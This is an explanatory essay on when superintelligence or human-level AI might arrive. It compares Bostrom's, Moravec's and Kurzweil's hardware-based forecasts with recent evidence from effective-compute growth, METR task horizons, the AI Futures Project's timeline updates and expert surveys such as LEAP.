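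By 1997, AI had repeatedly fallen short of what was promised, and some people took this as evidence that human-level AI was impossible or very far away. Bostrom attributed the failures to slow hardware. For decades, AI researchers had used computers that performed about a million instructions per second, which is comparable to an insect's brain on Moravec's scale. Even the lower estimate for a human brain is 100 million times higher.

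Computers in general had become much faster over the same period, but the ones AI researchers used had not. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, explains that the researchers' budgets shrank as fast as computing became cheaper. In the mid-1960s they had machines that cost $10 million, but by the late 1980s they were using $10,000 workstations that were no faster. In the 1990s the power available to them grew from about 1 million instructions per second to more than 100 million in 1997, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive cars across the country. The timing supports Bostrom's explanation, although researchers had also improved their methods.

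The computer scientist John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's doctoral adviser, disagreed that slow hardware was the real obstacle. McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, argued that the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. He believed that AI needed fundamentally new ideas, and that nobody could predict when these would come. The machines of the 1970s may have been too slow, and researchers may also have lacked the ideas to use faster ones. Bostrom's argument shows that the earlier failure is weak evidence against future success, but not that slow hardware was the only obstacle.

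The economist Robin Hanson made a related complaint in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He wrote that Moravec's paper had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive, but that its major flaw was that it failed to anticipate and answer objections.

Bostrom was more confident that people would want to build superintelligence. Each improvement in computers and software brings profits, better medicines or relief from boring and dangerous work, and armed forces want better AI too. He saw no natural point at which opponents could persuade everyone to stop. Resistance might become strong as AI neared human level and people began to fear for the survival of the species. Even then, he thought development would probably continue, because some people would not mind machines gradually replacing humans, and others would be driven by profit, curiosity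 or ideology. A ban would have to overcome all of these motives, and someone would have to enforce it.

This is a good argument that development would not stop for long, but a weaker one that it would not slow down. A ten-year delay would have little effect on whether superintelligence ever arrives, but it could easily push its arrival past 2033.

The remaining premise is that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. Bostrom's main reasons were that AI would help design better AI, that faster hardware would make the same programs run faster, and that one machine could copy another's skills without repeating its training.

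### Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil also compared the brain's computing power with that of future machines, but they asked when an affordable computer would match it. Moravec thought that supercomputers would be powerful enough within about ten years, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any human can do. He therefore based his forecast on when the price would fall to about $1,000, and predicted that home computers would match the brain before 2030. He compared the growth in computer performance to water slowly flooding a landscape of human abilities. The water had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess, and at the current rate it would cover the highest peaks, including social interaction, within another half century.

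In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections, as Bostrom did, but used different numbers. He assumed $10^{11}$ neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would reach this level around 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, halves the estimate to $10^{16}$ but keeps the date. In that book he also predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045, as Fortune (2026) recounts.

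| Forecast | Brain's computing power (ops) | Type of computer | When it matches the brain | What AI can do, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2024 | superintelligence possible by 2033 |
| Moravec | $10^{14}$ | home computer | before 2030 | match humans at everything by about 2050 |
| Kurzweil | $2 \times 10^{16}$, later $10^{16}$ | $1,000 computer | about 2023 | human-level AI around 2029 |

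Kurzweil trusted the hardware trend much further into the future than Bostrom did. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, but thought that another technology, such as three-dimensional chips, would then take over. To explain why growth should continue, he offered a simple model. Computing power is proportional to what people know about building computers, and more computing power helps them learn more. If $W$ is this knowledge and $k$ is a constant, then

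$$\frac{dW}{dt} = kW,$$

so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. Growth is faster still if people also spend more on computing each year. But the model assumes that each new piece of knowledge is as useful as the last. If the easy improvements come first, growth could slow down even while knowledge keeps increasing.

Kurzweil agreed that powerful hardware is "necessary but not sufficient", and like Bostrom he expected the software to come from studying the brain. But he relied more on scanning brains, first dead ones in thin slices and later living ones with tiny robots in the bloodstream. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he predicted that people would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029. The three forecasts are not fully independent, because they all extrapolate the same hardware trend and Bostrom took his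 lower estimate of the brain's power from Moravec.

### How far the premises support the conclusion

The argument needs enough computing power, working software, people willing to build the system, and a fairly quick step beyond human level. It doesn't strictly need the explanation of AI's earlier failures, which only answers an objection. If that explanation is wrong, the objection becomes stronger, but superintelligence could still arrive on time. The forecast about neuroscience is not strictly necessary either, because Bostrom presents imitating the brain as one of several possible ways to write the software. Without an alternative, though, his case for an early date depends on the wild guess about 2012.

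The schedule also has a gap after 2012, when scientists might, by Bostrom's estimate, know enough to start writing brain-like software. Programmers would then have to build the system and correct its mistakes. The paper published in 2000 describes the result as a machine with a toddler's ability to learn, which would still need an education. A fast computer might learn much more quickly than a child, but Bostrom never estimates how long this education would take. If the knowledge and the computers were both available in 2012, there would be 21 years to build and teach the system before 2033, but on his slowest hardware dates there would be no time left.

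Even someone who finds each premise likely can doubt the conclusion, because the necessary ones must all be true together. Suppose that the computing power, the software, the willingness to build and the quick final step each have an 80 percent chance of being in place on time, given that the ones before them are. The chance of all four is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

These numbers are only an illustration, but Bostrom reached a similar conclusion. He later added four postscripts to the paper, and in the first three he mostly reported that hardware was on or ahead of schedule. In 2005 he noted that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. He also discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in great detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ ops,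 two hundred times his original upper figure. He treated this as a possible upper limit on the computing power needed for human-level intelligence, since a less detailed simulation might work just as well.

In the last postscript, from March 2008, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately. He had set out the reasons for expecting superintelligence in the first third of the century, without denying that there were reasons against it. Taking everything into account, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent, but still thought it likely enough to take seriously. This estimate would not be refuted if 2033 passed without superintelligence. The forecasts for hardware and neuroscience are easier to check because each gives a year by which something should have happened.

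## The view that large-scale machine learning will get there within a few years

Bostrom looked to neuroscience for the software for superintelligence because he doubted that backpropagation would work in very large networks. AI companies have since scaled up backpropagation, and it underlies every leading AI system of 2026. People who expect superintelligence within a few years think more computing power and better training methods will be enough, even if nobody first finds out how the brain learns.

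Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network reads an enormous amount of text and code and learns to predict what comes next. The text supplies the detailed feedback that Bostrom thought would be hard to find, because each prediction can be compared with the real next word. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the result.

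The case for an early date starts with training resources, which grow about tenfold a year. AI systems have become more capable as these resources have grown, and since late 2025 they seem to have improved faster. AI research is also mostly programming and experiments with measurable results, the kind of work at which AI improves fastest. A system can therefore help build one that excels at everything before it does so itself. This is Good's old argument, and the best answer to the objection that AI is strong only in a few technical fields.

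### Who expects it

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a fictional company whose AI takes over AI research. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also expects very rapid progress very soon, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, as Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

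The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have made similar forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that all three had predicted AGI within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said his company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged unlikely to come true. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

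These people raise money on the promise of powerful AI, so their optimism alone is weak evidence. A statement in a securities filing deserves a little more weight, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of in these filings.

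Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more cautious. They can't rule out that AI progress will keep accelerating over the next few years, but they think it may equally run into the natural limits of present methods by the end of the decade. Their report is relevant here mainly because it sets out how fast the resources are growing.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues break its growth into growth in computing power per dollar, spending on hardware, and algorithmic efficiency. Computing power per dollar has multiplied by about 1.5 each year for six decades, which is Moore's law in the form Bostrom preferred. Spending on AI hardware has multiplied by about 2.5 each year over the last decade. The product of these two rates is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the computation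 used in the largest training runs.

The third factor is software. The amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen to about a third each year. Researchers have measured this with AlexNet, a 2012 program for recognizing objects in photographs, by working out how much less computation later programs need to do equally well. Most of the gain came from many small improvements that add up, rather than from a few breakthroughs. All three factors together give

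$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

times as much effective compute each year.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on computing this year and gets 100 units of it. Next year it spends $250 million, and each million buys 1.5 units, so it gets 375. Better algorithms also need only one unit to do what used to take three, so the company can train a system that would have taken 1,125 units the year before.

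Genewein and colleagues round the yearly growth factor down to 10. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of a thousand in three years and ten billion ($10^{10}$) in a decade. For every copy of an AI system that people can run today, they could then run ten billion copies, more than the number of human beings.

The figure for a decade is very sensitive to the yearly one. Without the rounding, it would be about three times as large. Some estimates put the algorithmic gain at 6 times a year instead of 3, which would raise the total to about $3 \times 10^{13}$. But spending can't keep growing at 2.5 times a year for a decade, because that would multiply it by more than 9,000. AI companies passed about $12 billion a year long ago, so at that rate they would end up needing more than the whole world produces, which is somewhat over $100 trillion a year.

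Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if spending stops growing. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI system by at least 75% each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. This makes it very likely that today's AI will become cheap and plentiful, but leaves open whether anyone will build a much smarter one.

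### From computing power to ability

To get from effective compute to superintelligence, the argument needs a further premise about how much ability each increase buys. Let $C_0$ be today's effective compute, so that after $t$ years it is $C_0 \times 10^t$. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount $b$ to ability $A$, then

$$A(t) = A(0) + b\,t,$$

and ability rises steadily, by ten equal steps in a decade. If ability is instead proportional to effective compute, then

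$$A(t) = A(0) \times 10^t,$$

and it grows ten billion times in the same decade. Genewein and colleagues say that a definitive answer is impossible, and that the truth could be either of these or anything in between.

Superintelligence could arrive soon even if growth is steady. It might be only three steps away, in which case ten equal steps would be more than enough, but nobody has measured the distance. It also matters what $A$ measures, because the same increase in computing power could bring several steps in mathematics and hardly any in judging people.

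The best-studied link between computing power and performance concerns pretraining. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a network's prediction error falls as its computing power grows. They have been accurate over limited ranges, although researchers have also found cases where the simple versions break down. The usual measure of error is log-perplexity, the average of

$$-\ln p$$

over all the words or pieces of code in a test set, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the one that really came next. If it always gave the right answer a probability of 1/8, its log-perplexity would be about 2.08, as if it were choosing at random among eight options.

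OpenAI recently published this figure for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of options the network is effectively choosing among used to shrink by about 2 percent a year and now shrinks by about 14 percent.

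This matters because one would expect diminishing returns to appear first in pretraining, and there is no sign of them here. However, the steeper line depends only on the models from 2026, which cover less than a year. Predicting OpenAI's code better also doesn't mean a model can write it, let alone decide what is worth writing.

### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures ability in a way that is easier to picture. It asks how long a task takes a skilled person, and then how long a task can be before AI usually fails at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, work through most of the tasks against the clock. AI models then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a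 curve that relates the chance of success to task length, which one can write as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI works on it. AI is typically several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. Stringing easy tasks together doesn't lengthen the horizon. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one.

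From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a task set that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

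A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long as a 40-hour week, so the horizon must double about 5.6 more times ($\log_2 50$) to reach it. If the trend continues at 3.6 months per doubling, this will take about 20 months, until the summer of 2028. At the old rate of seven months, it would take until early 2030. Even this large change in the growth rate moves the date by less than two years, which is one reason people who trust the trend tend to expect big changes soon whichever rate they use.

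A model with a year-long horizon at 50 percent would still fail often. If $\beta$ is 1, the formula gives an 80 percent horizon a quarter as long as the 50 percent one, and a 99 percent horizon about a hundredth as long. A model with a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent could then do ten-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. These figures are illustrative, because METR doesn't report the 99 percent horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure. It has found that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at similar rates.

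The long end of the scale is more doubtful. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In May it warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The new tasks address this, but hiring experts for weeks at a time is expensive, so longer horizons are likely to depend more on estimates.

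The same multiple may also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose fairly evenly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the recent growth, which took place above 30 minutes.

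The type of task makes an even larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and two or three times shorter on typical tasks inside AI companies. Naam (2026) finds a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work, Naam calculates that at 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from test scores are 33 times those seen inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google. For the best model available on September 1, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from the same OpenAI data, which implies that the real horizon is about 12 minutes.

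Part of this gap may come from setting the success threshold at 80 percent. Some real requests are impossible or poorly explained. If a quarter of the requests at every length were like that, no AI could reach 80 percent at any length, and its horizon would be zero however capable it was. Naam discusses this objection, which probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict, and a constant share of impossible requests would not obviously cause that.

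METR's new tasks show a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models asked to design new tests of AI produced no designs that METR's staff found useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Longer horizons alone would not amount to superintelligence, because METR compares AI with competent professionals who are new to a project, whereas Bostrom's definition compares it with the best people in each field.

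### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The evidence that changed most forecasts in November 2026 came from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there interviewing employees and studying internal data, without payment from the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

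The public part of the estimate rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, by about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but that range covers only chance variation under one method. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

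The new trend rests on few data points, and more than one line fits them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. The scores of unreleased models count against this. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. If so, progress is still faster than before, but part of last year's gain was a one-time jump.

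METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a part when it began in late 2025. Readers can't check this guess, because Anthropic removed the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw all of it.

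In the one case where outsiders can compare private evidence with the public version, the private evidence pointed to faster progress. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said these models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

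Doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up of the research itself. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, researchers mainly improve algorithms, which are only one part of effective compute. In the figures of Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows 11.25 times a year, with hardware and spending contributing a factor of 3.75 and algorithms a factor of 3. If AECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace means that effective compute must grow by $11.25^2$, or about 127 times a year. With hardware and spending still contributing only 3.75, algorithms would have to improve about 34 times a year instead of 3, which is 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's estimate is slightly lower, at 2 to 3 times as fast.

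Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labor and computing power matter equally, in which case researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for easy ideas running out sooner when research goes faster, Cotra puts the required speedup at about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because Cotra considers substantially higher or lower values plausible and people are bad at estimating how much faster a tool makes them. When Anthropic used a staff survey in an earlier risk report, METR (2026) criticized its small sample and the framing of its questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence.

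### The forecast of November 10, 2026

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for 80 percent of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* combined these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This figure follows from treating the causes as factors that multiply, since $2^{0.8}$ is about 1.74. It put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

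Most of the new dates are for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | What it assumes or extends | When SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing research keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
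| Labor uplift | the speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | each new point on the index speeds up research by more than the last | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate; July 2027 if all the automation came in the past year |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | better software alone can keep progress accelerating | sometime in 2027, with superintelligence in about a year |
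| AI Futures Model | AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 | median of February 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | the same, and by 1.2 times in May 2026 | later than in the row above |

The first method gives July or September, depending on whether one includes uncertainty about its settings. Lifland and colleagues also describe its result as SAR by the end of 2027. Several of the simple methods leave out further speed-up from automation, so their forecasts may be too late. The AI Futures Model, a computer simulation of AI progress, includes this speed-up. The forecasters run it many times with different settings and keep only the runs that match METR's estimates.

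After weighing these results, the forecasters all predict that SAR will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, the threshold just below superintelligence, will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that no one deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. They expect that once an AI can take over AI research, it will quickly produce better AI.

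The number of methods makes the forecast look better supported than it is. Most rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's staff report, so an error in either would affect several dates. Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

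One of his reasons is that small differences in an accelerating trend lead to very different dates. The two speed-ups in the last row of the table are an example. AI added 0.2 times the normal pace of progress in May and 0.7 times in November. If this addition grows by another 0.5 every six months, progress will be 2.7 times as fast as normal in November 2027, but if it is multiplied by 3.5 every six months, progress will be 9.6 times as fast. Two points aren't enough to determine which curve to use, and both are themselves estimates.

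The forecasters' own model had made METR's result look very unlikely. In August, even its most aggressive version, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. They have since tried changing the model's settings and structure to find out what went wrong, without reaching a firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations concerns AI that is close to automating all coding but can't do it yet. The other possibility is that the model was roughly right and METR's estimate is too high. Forecasters should change their views substantially in response to such an unlikely result only if the evidence for it is strong, and most of the evidence for this one is secret.

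### How the dates have moved

When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI. They added a note in November 2025 explaining that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still put most of its probability on later years. Their later forecasts use other milestones, the earliest of which is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

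| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| start of 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50 percent chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | SAR | probably in 2027 (all authors) |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

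Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to METR's time horizons. New models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80 percent horizon that he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this second change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

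By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, but their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier. The second method takes the coding speed-up $u$, estimates how quickly $u - 1$ doubles, and extends the trend until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder.

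The largest change came three months later. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. By November he expected SAR, a more demanding milestone, in 2027, about two years before that date. The group deserves credit for publishing its revisions and the reasons for them, but a forecast that moved two years in eleven months could easily move again, in either direction, with another year of data.

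## The view that it is further off, or cannot be dated

Most surveyed researchers and forecasters expect even human-level AI to arrive much later than the AI Futures Project does. Some people think decades of work remain. Others expect very capable AI soon but think it will change the world slowly, and still others think nobody can forecast the date well enough to name a year. Different evidence bears on each view. For example, faster progress than expected would be evidence against later dates, but it would also be further evidence that people forecast AI badly.

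### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports the largest survey of its kind, conducted in the fall of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. The survey team contacted AI researchers with recent papers at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 percent, took part.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. The definition is demanding, though unlike Bostrom's it doesn't require machines to surpass humans by any particular margin.

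Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's answers, giving the chance of arrival by year $t$, and averaged the curves:

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

The respondents' average probability reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. Dates calculated this way may not match any respondent's own estimate. If half the respondents were certain of a date before 2035 and the other half of a date after 2080, the average would reach 50 percent by 2035 and stay there until 2080.

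The same question produced a date of 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date moved only one year earlier between the first two surveys, then 13 years earlier between the last two.

Another group of respondents answered a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their 50 percent date was 2116, 48 years earlier than in the previous survey but 69 years later than the date for every *task*. The 69-year gap makes little sense if an occupation is a set of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reported a gap in the first survey in the series, whose 352 respondents put full automation 122 years away.

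Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. Before forecasting full automation, the respondents who were asked about occupations had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. The job they named most often was computer and mathematical work, the area where AI has since improved fastest.

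A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. Those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away. The researchers weighted both versions equally, so 2047 is a compromise between about 2040 and 2057. Such a large effect from wording suggests that most respondents had no settled date in mind.

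These dates are for machines that outperform human workers, and most respondents expected anything like superintelligence to come later. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of that point, and a 60 percent chance within thirty.

Some of the survey's narrower forecasts have already turned out far too late. Respondents thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey.

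### A 2026 panel that still gives 2050

The best current support for a later date comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's survey of April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, with running costs no more than five times the cost of human labor.

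The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The figure of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. Combining the two medians gives only a rough guide to what any one expert believes, but it puts the overall chance by 2050 at

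$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4.$$

An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. The experts' actual even-odds date is therefore closer to 2057.

| Asked in | Who answered | What machines must do | 50 percent date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 170 people, many from an AGI conference | most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 to 2050 | 27 to 38 |
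| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | the same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | the same | 2047 | 24 |
| spring 2026 | LEAP experts | outperform strong professionals at 90 percent of non-physical tasks | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran the earliest of these surveys. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of their 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI probably think it is achievable, so this mix may have made the survey's estimated date too early.

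LEAP's bar is in most ways lower than the 2023 survey's, because it leaves out physical work and allows failure on a tenth of tasks. Its experts still gave a later date, even though they answered after two and a half more years of progress. This shows that a late date remained a normal expert view in the spring of 2026, but not that anyone's estimate moved back, because different people answered.

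LEAP's results also need careful wording, because it asks members to predict what *other members* will say. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel, a reader reported that the institute had corrected an earlier result for this reason. The institute had presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the average expert had predicted that 23 percent of the panel would say that the state of AI most closely matched the rapid scenario.

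Progress soon overtook the panel's near-term forecasts. Members estimated the length, by METR's measure, of the longest software task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. Naam's extrapolation from test scores had passed eight hours by September 2026, though the figure for real work inside AI companies was far lower.

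Someone whose forecast about software was years too late could still be right about 2050 if the remaining abilities are much harder to build. But an expert who keeps the late date now needs a reason to think they are much harder.

### Why the remaining abilities might take decades

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that systems trained to predict the next word cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they have no internal model of how the world works, no grounding in the senses and no capacity to plan. In October 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he estimated that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer, according to a review for RAND by Sarma and colleagues. He has proposed a different kind of network, which learns abstract descriptions of what it observes instead of generating words one at a time.

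The supply of text is another possible limit. One estimate in the RAND review is that language models will use up the stock of high-quality public writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train on AI-generated text, but it is unclear whether this can fully replace human writing.

A more pessimistic argument is that present systems may be unable to invent their own replacements. If the next step needs a conceptual leap they can't make, people will have to make it, and AI that speeds up routine research won't bring that leap much closer. This directly challenges the expectation that AI will soon take over AI research.

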